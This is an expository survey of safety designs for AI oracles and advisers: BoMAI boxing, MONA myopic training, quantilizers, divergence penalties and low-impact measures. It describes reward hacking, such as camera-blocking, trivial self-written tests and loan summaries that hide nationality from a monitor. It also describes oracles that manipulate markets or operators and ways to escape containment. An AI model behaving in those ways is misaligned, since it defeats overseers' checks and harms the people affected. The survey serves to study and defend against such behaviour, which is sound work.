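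An oracle asked "Which share will rise most next week?" can make its own answer come true. Suppose that share A would rise by 5%, B by 4% and C by 1%, and that traders add six percentage points to whichever share the oracle names. If it names C, C rises by 7%, ahead of A's 5%. Naming A or B would also prove correct, so the oracle earns full marks whatever it answers, and in effect it decides which company gets the money. Limiting the answer to five bits offers no protection, because the name of one company is enough to move a market.

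A designer can check a question by comparing the leading answer's margin with the largest boost a rival could get from being mentioned. In the first example, the lead is 15,000 vials and the boost to the second region is 2,500. In the second example, the lead is one point and the boost is six. This check requires only an upper limit on readers' reactions, whereas Heitzig's sets require an estimate of the reaction to every candidate answer.

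### Advice with no obvious right answer

Some advice can't be checked against a correct answer, even afterwards. If the ministry funds whichever of 32 research projects the oracle recommends, it can't tell whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the recommended project and a random one from the same list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. The projects' scores can be entirely subjective. A good year or a generous panel raises both scores, so it doesn't affect the difference between them.

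Half of the research money then goes to projects chosen at random. A single comparison is also weak evidence. If the marks of similar projects typically differ from their average by 20 points, the ministry needs about 32 pairs of projects to measure the oracle's average advantage to within about five points. The judges also shouldn't know which project the oracle recommended.

The oracle's best choice is the project that the judges will rate highest, which may have flaws that appear only after they have reported. The method also lengthens the episode. If projects take five years, anything the answer causes in that time can affect the score.

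### How long results should count

The designer therefore has to choose how long an episode lasts as well as how long the list is. An episode that lasts until March rewards leaving out the solvent, and marking answers the same afternoon removes that reward.

A short episode also removes the reward for advice that proves good only later. A new way of making the drug might look worse than the idle line to every reviewer and still prove far better by March. Training on marks given the same afternoon will discourage that advice. The adviser can still produce a ten-year plan, since reviewers can mark it on how well they expect it to work, but it won't learn to produce plans whose value reviewers could recognize only from the results.

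Setting the objective to ignore later rewards may not be enough, either, as some of Krueger and colleagues' learners showed.

### A sealed room

BoMAI, short for "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", is a complete theoretical design built around short episodes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter presented it in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and in a longer journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021).

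1. The computer stands in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1.
2. The system chooses its text to maximise the total reward for the current episode.
3. If the operator presses the button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero.

Anything the operator does outside comes after the last reward, so the system gains nothing from influencing it. The system sometimes lets a human mentor choose the text, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share of these choices shrinks towards zero and that the system eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

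One gap remains because the system has to learn where its reward comes from. It might infer that the reward is the number the operator types, or the number stored in a certain memory cell. Both theories fit the evidence as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If the system acts on the second theory, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later alters the cell.

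Cohen and colleagues make the second theory less likely by penalising models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If tracking the outside world takes ten extra units, a β of 0.5 makes that model about 1,000 times less likely at the start, and a β of 0.1 makes it ten billion times less likely. A very small β also penalises accurate models of a complicated room, so the system would need more evidence before adopting one.

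The safety result depends on several assumptions:

- The system's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing. To satisfy this, the system would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives, so nobody can run it.
- Every sufficiently accurate model in which outside events can affect the reward takes more memory than the truth. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues compared ten simulated control tasks and found that those with more variables generally needed larger networks. These were unrelated tasks, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of adding an outside world to the same room.
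- No information leaves the room while the door is shut, and nobody has tampered with the computer.

Even then, the guarantee applies only in the long run. As β approaches zero, the probability that the system's model eventually becomes and stays harmless approaches 1. The theorem gives no time by which this must happen, and the guarantee does not cover early episodes.

The operator also has to judge every answer without leaving the room or telephoning the factory, so the system earns its reward by being convincing. Cohen and colleagues accept this but don't consider it dangerous, because people can discover that an answer was faulty and try again. They suggest using a later episode to ask for the best argument that a proposal will fail. Their reply works against a system that tries to seize power, but less well when the harm comes before anyone finds the fault, as when patients take a drug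 made from a convincing but faulty recipe.

### Replacing results with approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested a more practical version, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with the rewards that follow it, but MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later.

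The difference appears when an early answer influences how people grade a later one. Suppose the ministry asks its adviser for criteria for judging plans, and then asks it for a plan.

| Criteria proposed | Reviewers' mark for the criteria | Mark for the plan under those criteria | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Easy | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favours the easy criteria because their total score is higher, 1.6 against 1.3. MONA counts only the first step, where the strict criteria score 0.8 and the easy ones 0.6, so it favours the strict ones. This works even if the reviewers don't notice that the easy criteria are part of a scheme.

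The first experiment had the same structure. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. The training environment ran the program against those tests and rewarded the model according to the share it passed. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, and programs that passed them but did badly on better tests the researchers had held back. MONA scored lower during training, but its programs did better on the held-back tests. The researchers scored both methods the same way and ran each ten times.

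In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's finances pointed to the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. With ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without nationality, because it had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones. It almost never triggered a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as the finances allowed, and switching an applicant's nationality made no difference to its results.

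The third experiment used a small grid in which a learner is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects this, but a learner that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Heath (2026) calculated rates for a neural-network version in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. Heath then tried replacing the ideal overseer with one trained on examples.

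| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best run with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained that learner for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. The learner usually failed at the task, so it had little opportunity to cheat.

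Farquhar and colleagues also varied the number of future steps that counted in the grid. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more likely. When they added errors to the overseer's estimates, the learner needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors, some horizons produced good work without cheating. A designer could look for a similar safe range by planting a known exploit in a test environment, lengthening the horizon until the system finds it, and then choosing a horizon well below that. The test can't show how many steps an unknown exploit would take. A longer horizon doesn't always improve performance, either. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which looking two steps ahead produces a worse total than looking one step ahead.

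The approval must not depend on what happens afterward. When Farquhar and colleagues graded the loan summaries by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision, the summaries began to encode nationality again. Grading the oracle by funding a recommended project beside a random one has the same weakness, because the grade depends on results. The ministry could instead have experts grade the recommendation before any work starts, but the oracle would then learn only as much as the experts can foresee. In a 2016 Go match, AlphaGo played a move that leading players first took for a blunder and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to teach such a move.

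MONA helps less with an adviser that answers one question at a time. It doesn't address a single answer that flatters the reviewer or leaves out the solvent, because the whole trick happens within one step. A plan with a hundred stages also counts as one step if the adviser delivers it in one message. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step no larger than reviewers can judge accurately, which for the ministry might mean approving a plan one stage at a time. They thought the systems of early 2025 were too weak to need MONA.

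### Answers that a machine can check

The strictest limit is to release only answers that a simple program has verified. The program can grade an answer without waiting for anyone to act on it, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the grade.

Mathematics is the field best suited to limiting an oracle's possible answers. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) treats computer algebra systems as primitive "math oracles". These systems calculate results such as integrals, which users mostly have to trust. A theorem prover accepts a result only if every step follows from stated axioms, which makes it more reliable but much more laborious to use. Sarma and Hay want to connect the two kinds of software because a more general AI could exploit flaws in a component to produce answers that people can't easily verify.

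A designer could leave the laborious work of writing formal proofs to the oracle and release a result only if a theorem prover accepts its proof. A result without such a proof could contain errors that nobody has noticed.

A successful proof check shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the checking program has no bugs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they asked. If the statement's conditions contradict each other, for example, the theorem is true but applies to nothing. A correct theorem can also do harm if it shows how to break a widely used code.

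The proof can carry a message as well. If a theorem has 1,024 valid proofs, the choice among them conveys ten bits, and long proofs can convey far more. A cautious designer could release only the theorem's statement and confirmation that its proof passed checking, but mathematicians would lose the ideas in the proof, which are often what they most want.

An oracle could prove to the ministry that a schedule gets 10,000 vials to hospitals by March if the idle line makes 500 a day for 20 days. The proof remains valid even if the line breaks down on the third day. It also remains valid if people with epilepsy lose their medicine, because the statement doesn't mention the solvent. An oracle can't prove the answers to many of the ministry's other questions, such as whether a supplier will keep its word.

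## Keeping advice close to what a human adviser would say

A designer can allow any answer that a trusted human adviser might give, and limit how much more often the system gives each answer than the adviser would. Unlike a list of approved answers, this doesn't exclude good plans just because nobody thought to list them.

### Why the top score is suspect

A score only estimates an answer's value, and some estimates are badly wrong. Suppose 10,000 plans for ending the antibiotic shortage would each bring between 0 and 6,000 vials. The scores are accurate for all of them except one useless plan, which scores 9,000. A system that picks the highest-scoring of ten random plans will choose the useless one about once in 1,000 attempts, while a system that compares all 10,000 will choose it every time.

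*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a similar failure in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers wanted short journeys but scored the system on average speed, which is a sensible substitute as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps to a highway, so traffic on the highway moved freely and average speed rose, while the drivers stuck on the ramps never arrived.

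### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It chooses an answer in three steps:

1. Take a trusted source of advice, such as an experienced pharmacist, and the probability that she would give each possible answer.
2. Rank the answers by score and keep the best fraction q of what she would say.
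3. Pick one of the remaining answers at random, in proportion to her probabilities.

If q is 1, the system imitates the pharmacist. As q approaches zero, the system comes closer to always picking the highest-scoring answer she might give.

Let p(a) be the probability that the pharmacist gives answer a. The kept answers have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. It therefore gives any answer with probability at most p(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm that the answer does, and is never negative, then

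expected harm ≤ sum of (p(a)/q) × h(a) = (1/q) × the pharmacist's own expected harm.

This bound holds for every possible h, so the designer doesn't have to define harm to use it. According to MIRI's summary of the proposal, *New paper* (2015), Taylor also showed that the quantilizer is the best rule under this limit on harm. The limit allows each answer a probability of up to p(a)/q, and the expected score is highest when the top answers each get their full allowance until the probabilities add up to 1.

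If the pharmacist is equally likely to suggest any of the 10,000 plans, she suggests the useless one once in 10,000 answers. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 picks at random from the top 100 plans, which include the useless one, so it suggests that plan once in 100 answers. That is 100 times as often as the pharmacist does, the largest increase the bound allows.

### Choosing q

Suppose that human advice does grave harm once in ten million answers, and that the ministry can tolerate once in 100,000. It then needs

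(1/q) × 1/10,000,000 ≤ 1/100,000,

so q must be at least 0.01. The last column below assumes that the scores of the pharmacist's answers follow a bell curve.

| q | Most frequent grave harm | Average score above the pharmacist's, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 million | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1 million | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 2.67 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.37 |

Each step multiplies the permitted harm by ten but raises the score by less than the step before. This is a reason to use the largest q that gives noticeably better advice, even if the ministry could tolerate a smaller one.

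The tolerable rate of grave harm should depend on how many questions people ask. At 200 questions a day, the ministry gets 73,000 answers a year, so a rate of one grave harm in 100,000 answers could mean one every 16 months. If the ministry will accept only one a century, q has to be at least 0.73, and the adviser will be little better than the pharmacist.

### Picking the best of several drafts

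Nobody can list every answer a pharmacist might give along with its probability. A writer for the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, told a reader that training a quantilizer is an open problem. But a designer who can sample answers from the source can get a similar effect without further training by using best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

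An answer can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × p(a). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability. Let F be the chance that one draw scores no higher than answer a, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers tie, best-of-n returns a with probability

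Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ ≤ n × (F − F⁻) = n × p(a).

The best of 100 drafts therefore has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer with a q of 0.01. Its average score is slightly lower, because in 37% of cases none of the 100 drafts is in the source's top 1%. On the bell curve, its average is 2.51 standard deviations above the pharmacist's, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer.

Choosing among more drafts can make the answers worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had language models solve school maths problems and used an imperfect reward model, a network trained to score answers, to choose among the drafts. As the number of drafts grew, the share of correct answers rose and then fell, although the reward model's scores kept rising. A designer could find where accuracy starts to fall by checking a sample of chosen answers for each number of drafts, but this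 works only for common errors, not for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

### Where the bound weakens

The ministry doesn't know how often its pharmacist's advice does grave harm. By the statistical rule used for erased answers, it would need 30 million answers with no grave harm to show that the rate is below one in ten million, and it would take about 400 years to ask that many questions. After 10,000 answers with no grave harm, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which a q of 0.01 could raise to 3%.

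Harm must also be counted separately from benefit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides an answer's real value into its score and whatever the score leaves out. The guarantee works if there is a limit on how much good the score can leave out. Otherwise, large unmeasured benefits can hide large unmeasured harms. Suppose that half of the pharmacist's bolder recommendations save ten lives and the other half cause ten deaths. On average they look harmless, but if the deadly ones happen to score higher, a q of 0.5 selects only those. To use the bound safely, the ministry has to count the deaths without subtracting the lives saved. Counted that way, ordinary medical advice probably causes harm far more often than once in ten million answers.

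Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but earned points for leaning forward. Systems trained to maximise the score did badly at the real task in all three, and the quantilizers did better. Only one quantilizer, the hopping robot's at a q of 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in a pinball game that was the only task to meet the conditions of the guarantee. A shortage of examples may have contributed, since Carey had 380 recorded pinball games and a q of 0.01 left about four to learn from.

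Over a series of linked answers, the increases in risk can multiply. Suppose the pharmacist recommends a certain solvent once in 1,000 answers and, independently, a certain temperature once in 1,000, and the combination is toxic. The pharmacist then recommends both once in a million pairs of answers. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 that chooses each part separately could recommend each once in ten answers and both once in 100 pairs, which is 10,000 times as often as the pharmacist. Five linked answers could multiply the risk by ten billion. If each answer caused harm separately, the total would still be at most 100 times the pharmacist's. The designer can restore the limit of 100 for linked answers by ranking complete plans instead of parts, but then someone has to score the complete plans.

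The limit applies to brilliant advice as well as harmful advice. If the pharmacist would suggest a way to make the drug without the solvent once in a million answers, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 will output it at most once in 10,000, and it will never output anything that she couldn't have said.

### Penalising divergence from a reference model

Developers of language models commonly use a softer version of the same idea. They start with a reference model, which has learned to imitate human answers, and train a copy of it to maximise

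expected score − β × divergence from the reference model.

The divergence is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer the trained model gives, take the natural logarithm of how many times likelier that answer is than under the reference model, then average over its answers. The unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the price of each nat. (It has nothing to do with the β in BoMAI.)

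As Beirami and colleagues note, this objective has an exact solution, in which each answer's probability is proportional to

its probability under the reference model × e^(score/β).

If scores run from 0 to 10, training can make an answer at most e^(10/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. β has to be at least 10/ln 100, or about 2.2, to match the quantilizer's factor of 100. Suppose a harmful answer has a score of 10 and a one-in-ten-million chance under the reference model, while nearly all other answers score 0. With a β of 1, the trained model gives the harmful answer about once in 450 times. With a β of 0.5, it does so 98% of the time. A designer who halves β because the advice seems too cautious may remove nearly all of the protection. If scores have no upper limit, this calculation gives no safe value of β.

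Some designers cap the divergence instead of penalizing it. The type of divergence matters a great deal, because KL divergence is an average, and a few answers can become vastly more likely without raising it much. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm, then subtracts 1. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its source and a chi-squared divergence of 99. The table shows how much each limit would let the probability of a one-in-ten-million harm rise.

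| Limit | Highest possible chance of the harm |
|---|---|
| Each answer at most 100 times as likely | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | about 1 in 320 |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | about 1 in 3 |

These are worst cases, in which the system uses its whole allowance on the harmful answer. It would do that if the harmful answer had by far the highest score.

### When the reference is a learned imitation

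Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, two of the designers of BoMAI, later worked with Bengio and Stuart Russell on a deeper problem with KL penalties. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), they point out that staying close to a model of a person doesn't guarantee staying close to the person. If the pharmacist would never give a certain answer but her imitator gives it once in 1,000 times, an adviser that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from her.

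They argue that even an ideal imitator would have this weakness. Suppose an unknown disease appears. The imitator has studied everything the pharmacist ever wrote, but has never seen her respond to this disease. Her records fit the theory that she will go on giving careful advice, but they fit equally well with the theory that she gives careful advice only until this disease appears and then says whatever scores highest. If the second theory takes 20 more bits to describe, an ideal imitator gives it about a millionth of the weight of the first. An adviser trained to maximise the score can adopt the second theory's behaviour for a one-time penalty of about 14 nats, then continue with it at almost no further penalty.

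Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the penalty depends on how simply the new event and the objective can be described, and not directly on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but the simplest one left becomes more complex extraordinarily slowly. The theorem concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build, so its relevance to real models is an empirical question.

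One partial test used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the reference model and a simulated student. A trained copy played the teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. With a budget of 20 nats of divergence from the reference model over a whole conversation, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which counted as neutral and earned the teacher half a point each. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few empty messages, after which the reference model predicted more of them. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently.

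A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the reference model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the trained teacher had probably moved further from real people than from the reference model that imitates them. Another language model, comparing transcripts, rated the untrained teacher above the 20-nat one 89% of the time and above the 10-nat one 85% of the time. The experiment included only six usable training runs, and silence is far less dangerous than the behaviour the theorem describes. Still, the experiment shows a score-maximising system finding a simple, unhuman habit within a fairly tight budget.

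The experiment also suggests how to set such a limit. Cohen and colleagues first tried a fixed penalty per nat, as developers usually do. A low penalty no longer restrained the teacher once it found a high-scoring strategy, and a high one kept it from learning anything. A fixed budget worked better. They recommend considering the total for a conversation instead of the average per word, since a longer conversation lowers the average but leaves more time for the bad habit.

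### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy uses an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps several plausible models of the pharmacist and gives each answer the lowest probability any of them assigns.

| Answer | Model A | Model B | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen the line | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Import the drug | 40% | 30% | 30% |
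| Something she would never say | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask the pharmacist | – | – | 20% |

Model B wrongly assigns some probability to the pharmacist giving the third answer, but model A assigns this zero probability. If one of the models is correct, the imitator never gives an answer more often than she would. A limit on divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the pharmacist.

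The designer has to decide how unlikely a model must be before the imitator drops it. Cohen and colleagues show that the cut-off α should be below the product of the acceptable chance of losing the correct model and that model's initial weight. If the ministry accepts a 1% chance and the correct model starts with a weight of one in a million, α must be below one in 100 million. Such a low cut-off keeps many models, which will often disagree, so the adviser will have to ask for help frequently. The theory guarantees that requests become rare in the long run but gives no estimate of how many a ministry would face in its first year. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible.

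### A penalty based on where the advice leads

Laidlaw and colleagues replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, which penalises very unusual behaviour much more heavily. They apply it to the situations that a system brings about as well as its individual choices. In a simulation of diabetes care, for example, a system scored partly on cost gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step. Each choice looked normal, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

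The researchers trained systems on flawed scores in five settings and measured the results with a separate score that represented the real goal. Higher numbers are better, and each penalty uses the coefficient that worked best.

| Setting | No penalty | Reference policy | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
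| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 |

With no penalty, every system did much worse than the policy it started from. The chi-squared penalty clearly helped where the effects of a series of choices build up, as with insulin. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing situations is the same as comparing answers, and the difference between the two penalties was small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot's "real" goal was also only the score from a larger reward model. The table somewhat overstates how well all the penalties work, because the researchers used the real goal to choose the best coefficients, which a designer with a flawed score can't do.

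Their theory gives a starting point for the coefficient that needs less information. If r is the correlation between the score and real value among the reference policy's choices, the coefficient should be √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the score. This is 0.6 standard deviations when r is 0.8, and 0.31 when r is 0.95. The ministry could estimate r by asking experts to rate the real value of a few hundred of the pharmacist's past answers.

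The same theorem gives another limit on q. In standard deviations, the improvement in real value over the reference policy is at least

(gain in score − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r.

A quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1. With a correlation of 0.8 and scores on a bell curve, a q of 0.5 raises the score by 0.80 and the theorem's square-root term is 0.60, so the advice is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.25. At a q of 0.1, the score rises by 1.75 but the square-root term is 1.80, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. Even a correlation of 0.95 would allow a q only as low as about 0.015, so the ministry's limit of 0.01 for rare harms is too low to guarantee better advice on average.

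Staying close to human advice also gives little protection against common human mistakes. Suppose the pharmacist forgets to mention the solvent in 5% of her reports, and these reports score highest because officials adopt them more readily. With any q of 0.05 or less, every report the AI gives will leave the solvent out. Because these reports are ordinary human advice, a penalty on unusual answers won't catch the harm to people with epilepsy. Catching it requires a penalty on changes in the world.

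## Measuring and penalising the side effects of advice

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wanted a penalty that works even when the designer can't list the harms to avoid. Their system maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is the task score and μR is the weighted impact penalty. In principle, R would cover the people with epilepsy even though nobody mentioned them.

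They put an upper limit on u but not on R. Suppose μ is 1 and u is the number of vials, with no limit. A plan to take over the world's solvent supply might yield 100 million vials with an R of 50 million, and its score of 50 million would beat every modest plan. If u stops rising at 6,000 vials, any plan with an R above 6,000 scores below zero, which is worse than doing nothing. The limit should also be fairly easy to reach, so the system has little to gain from extreme measures.

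### The world without the system

The baseline for R is a world in which the attempt to switch the system on failed. To make this possible, Armstrong and Levinstein send the starting signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. R compares the futures expected if the signal gets through and if it doesn't. As with erasure events, the chance of a block can be very small without affecting the comparison. Armstrong and Levinstein also seal the system in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two futures then comes from the system's decisions.

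Every action changes the future in some way. If reading an answer delays an official by a minute, the weather will eventually be different. R should therefore count only differences that the system could predict beforehand. This leaves out accidents that nobody could foresee, but also harms that the system misses through ignorance. An adviser that doesn't know about the solvent predicts no shortage of epilepsy drugs, so its R for the idle line is zero.

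### Putting a number on change

One way to measure R is to describe the world with billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices in Shanghai. Nobody has to measure these variables, because the system only estimates how likely each combination of their values is with and without itself. R is the largest difference between the two probabilities for any combination. A system that took over the world could hardly avoid disturbing some of these variables, while one that recommended imports would leave nearly all of them unchanged.

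This measure misses any harm that its variables don't reflect, so the ministry would need a variable for seizures treated in hospital. Physical size is a poor guide to which variables to include. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats Armstrong's argument that, measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone would be trivial compared with slightly unbalancing the Earth, which would shift the planets' orbits over a billion years.

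The formula also gets weaker as the designer adds variables. Suppose that 1,000 combinations are equally likely without the adviser, and a completely different 1,000 are equally likely with it. The two futures have nothing in common, but no single combination differs in probability by more than 0.001. Half the sum of the absolute differences would be a better measure, because it equals 1 in this case. R can't exceed 1 under either measure, so μ has to be larger than the limit on u. Otherwise the system could incur the full penalty and still gain overall.

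R can instead measure how much it matters to know that the system ran. The designer collects many utility functions, covering roughly everything people might care about, and R is the largest change this knowledge makes to the expected value of any of them. If one function counts people with epilepsy who have their medicine, and the idle line lowers its expected value by 2,000, then R is at least 2,000. This measure depends on the units, since counting tablets instead of patients would make the same harm look much larger. It also treats improvements as impacts, such as an increase in the number of cured infections.

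Another way to measure an event's impact is by how easy it is to detect later. If no record remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine giving an ideal reasoner a growing random sample of facts about the world in, say, 50 years, until it has better than ten-to-one evidence on whether the system ran. If the system had reorganised the world, a small sample would be enough. They define R as the share of the facts needed, but R rises as impact falls, so a designer would have to invert it before subtracting it as a penalty. Even then, a few hundred unexplained deaths might be penalised less than a famous, harmless theorem because they leave less trace. The system could also lower its penalty by hiding evidence that it ran.

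The most abstract measure compares the overall shape of the two probability distributions over futures. Without a powerful optimiser, the number of vials in hospitals next March might be anywhere from 0 to 10,000. If it is almost certain to be 9,990 with the system running, something is controlling it. This measure can miss changes because different futures can have the same shape. If the adviser ended the antibiotic shortage and caused an equally uncertain shortage of the epilepsy drug, the averages and spreads could look the same. Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't work here because the system is certain to be running in one distribution and certain not to be in the other, which makes the divergence infinite. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest looking for a bounded alternative but don't settle on one.

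### Useful advice is itself an impact

All four measures count the good effects of advice as well as the harmful ones. This is awkward for an adviser, whose purpose is to change what people do. The table compares the ministry's plans, with μ set to 1.

| Answer | Vials | Epilepsy shortage | U if R counts only the epilepsy shortage | U if R counts both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
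| Reopen the idle line | 6,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | −2,000 |
| Import the drug | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |

If R counts both changes, even the harmless plan is no better than silence. The designer could leave the vials out of R, but would also have to exclude the other effects of ending the shortage, such as shorter hospital stays and money freed for other things. Armstrong and Levinstein add that people might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI system had done something, which could influence economic policy or later AI research. There may then be no value of μ that allows useful advice but prevents dangerous advice.

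They propose several ways to let intended effects through. The simplest is to leave the message out of the penalty, R. If the system doesn't run, a random generator sends a message in its place. R compares the world in which the system sent a given message with the world in which the generator happened to send the same one. Whatever readers do in response happens in both worlds, so it adds nothing to R. Only influence by other routes counts, such as a copy of the system escaping over a network.

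This version of R does not cover the content of the message, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. That gap is especially serious for an oracle, which by definition can affect the world only through its messages. The ministry's oracle incurs no penalty for recommending the idle line, and R only reinforces the box that confines it.

### Conditioning on success

A more promising proposal is to compare only the worlds in which the advice turned out well. Suppose the system recommends one of 1,000 stocks, or one is drawn at random if the system is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the system's owners announce that the advice was good. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to this announcement. The penalty R compares the world where the system's pick succeeded with the world where a random pick did.

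A lucky pick leaves the rest of the world much as it was, so the system incurs only a small penalty R for finding the best stock. If it made its stock win by ruining the other companies, the result would look nothing like a lucky pick, and R would be large. Armstrong and Levinstein call the system a "probability pump" because it makes a good result that might have happened anyway much more likely. The method works only when success is reasonably possible without the system. Random text would almost never describe a cure for cancer, so a world in which it did would be too strange to serve as a baseline.

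The ministry could apply this to its list of 32 measures. Suppose that four of them, including the idle line, would end the shortage, and that only the idle line uses the solvent. A random pick succeeds one time in eight, and the successful picks cause an average epilepsy shortage of 2,000 ÷ 4 = 500. Recommending the idle line differs from that average by 1,500, and recommending any of the other three differs by 500. Ending the shortage adds nothing to R because it happens in both worlds, so the penalty is now lower for a harmless plan.

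If three of the four successful plans used the solvent, the average would be 1,500. The harmful plans would then differ from it by 500 and the harmless one by 1,500, so the harmless plan would receive the larger penalty. Conditioning on success therefore protects people only from side effects that are unusual among successful plans.

### Two systems and a laser

Armstrong and Levinstein's last example is an asteroid that people want to deflect with a laser. A single low-impact system wouldn't help, because saving the Earth would have an enormous impact. So they use two systems, Alice and Bob, and score each one only on what would happen if the other were off.

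Alice supplies the laser's horizontal coordinate and Bob supplies the vertical one. Alice's penalty covers the world in which Bob is off. In that world the laser would have no vertical coordinate and would miss, so Alice can give the right answer at almost no penalty. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Since both are in fact running, the laser hits the asteroid. If Alice tried to use its answer to escape, the effects would appear even with Bob off, so Alice's penalty would count them.

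Neither penalty covers the combined effect of the two coordinates. If pieces of the asteroid fell on a city, neither Alice nor Bob would be penalised. Somebody still has to vet the complete answer, as with the split production recipe. The method also fails if the systems find out about each other. Each would have to explain the other's activity while assuming that the other is off, and nobody can predict what either would do then. The method suits advice because sealed advisers are easier to keep apart than robots.

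### Reachability and the rescued vase

Later researchers turned these ideas into penalties that a program can calculate. They tested the penalties mostly in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which a learner moves one square at a time.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined side effects by what the learner can no longer bring about. Earlier methods penalised any action that made it impossible to return to the starting situation, so they gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how easily the learner can reach each possible situation. If the quickest route to a situation takes N steps, its reachability is 0.99ᴺ, or zero if there is no route. An action that lengthens a route from 10 steps to 20 lowers the reachability by 0.09, and one that closes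 the route lowers it by 0.90. The penalty is the average reduction in reachability across all situations, compared with the baseline.

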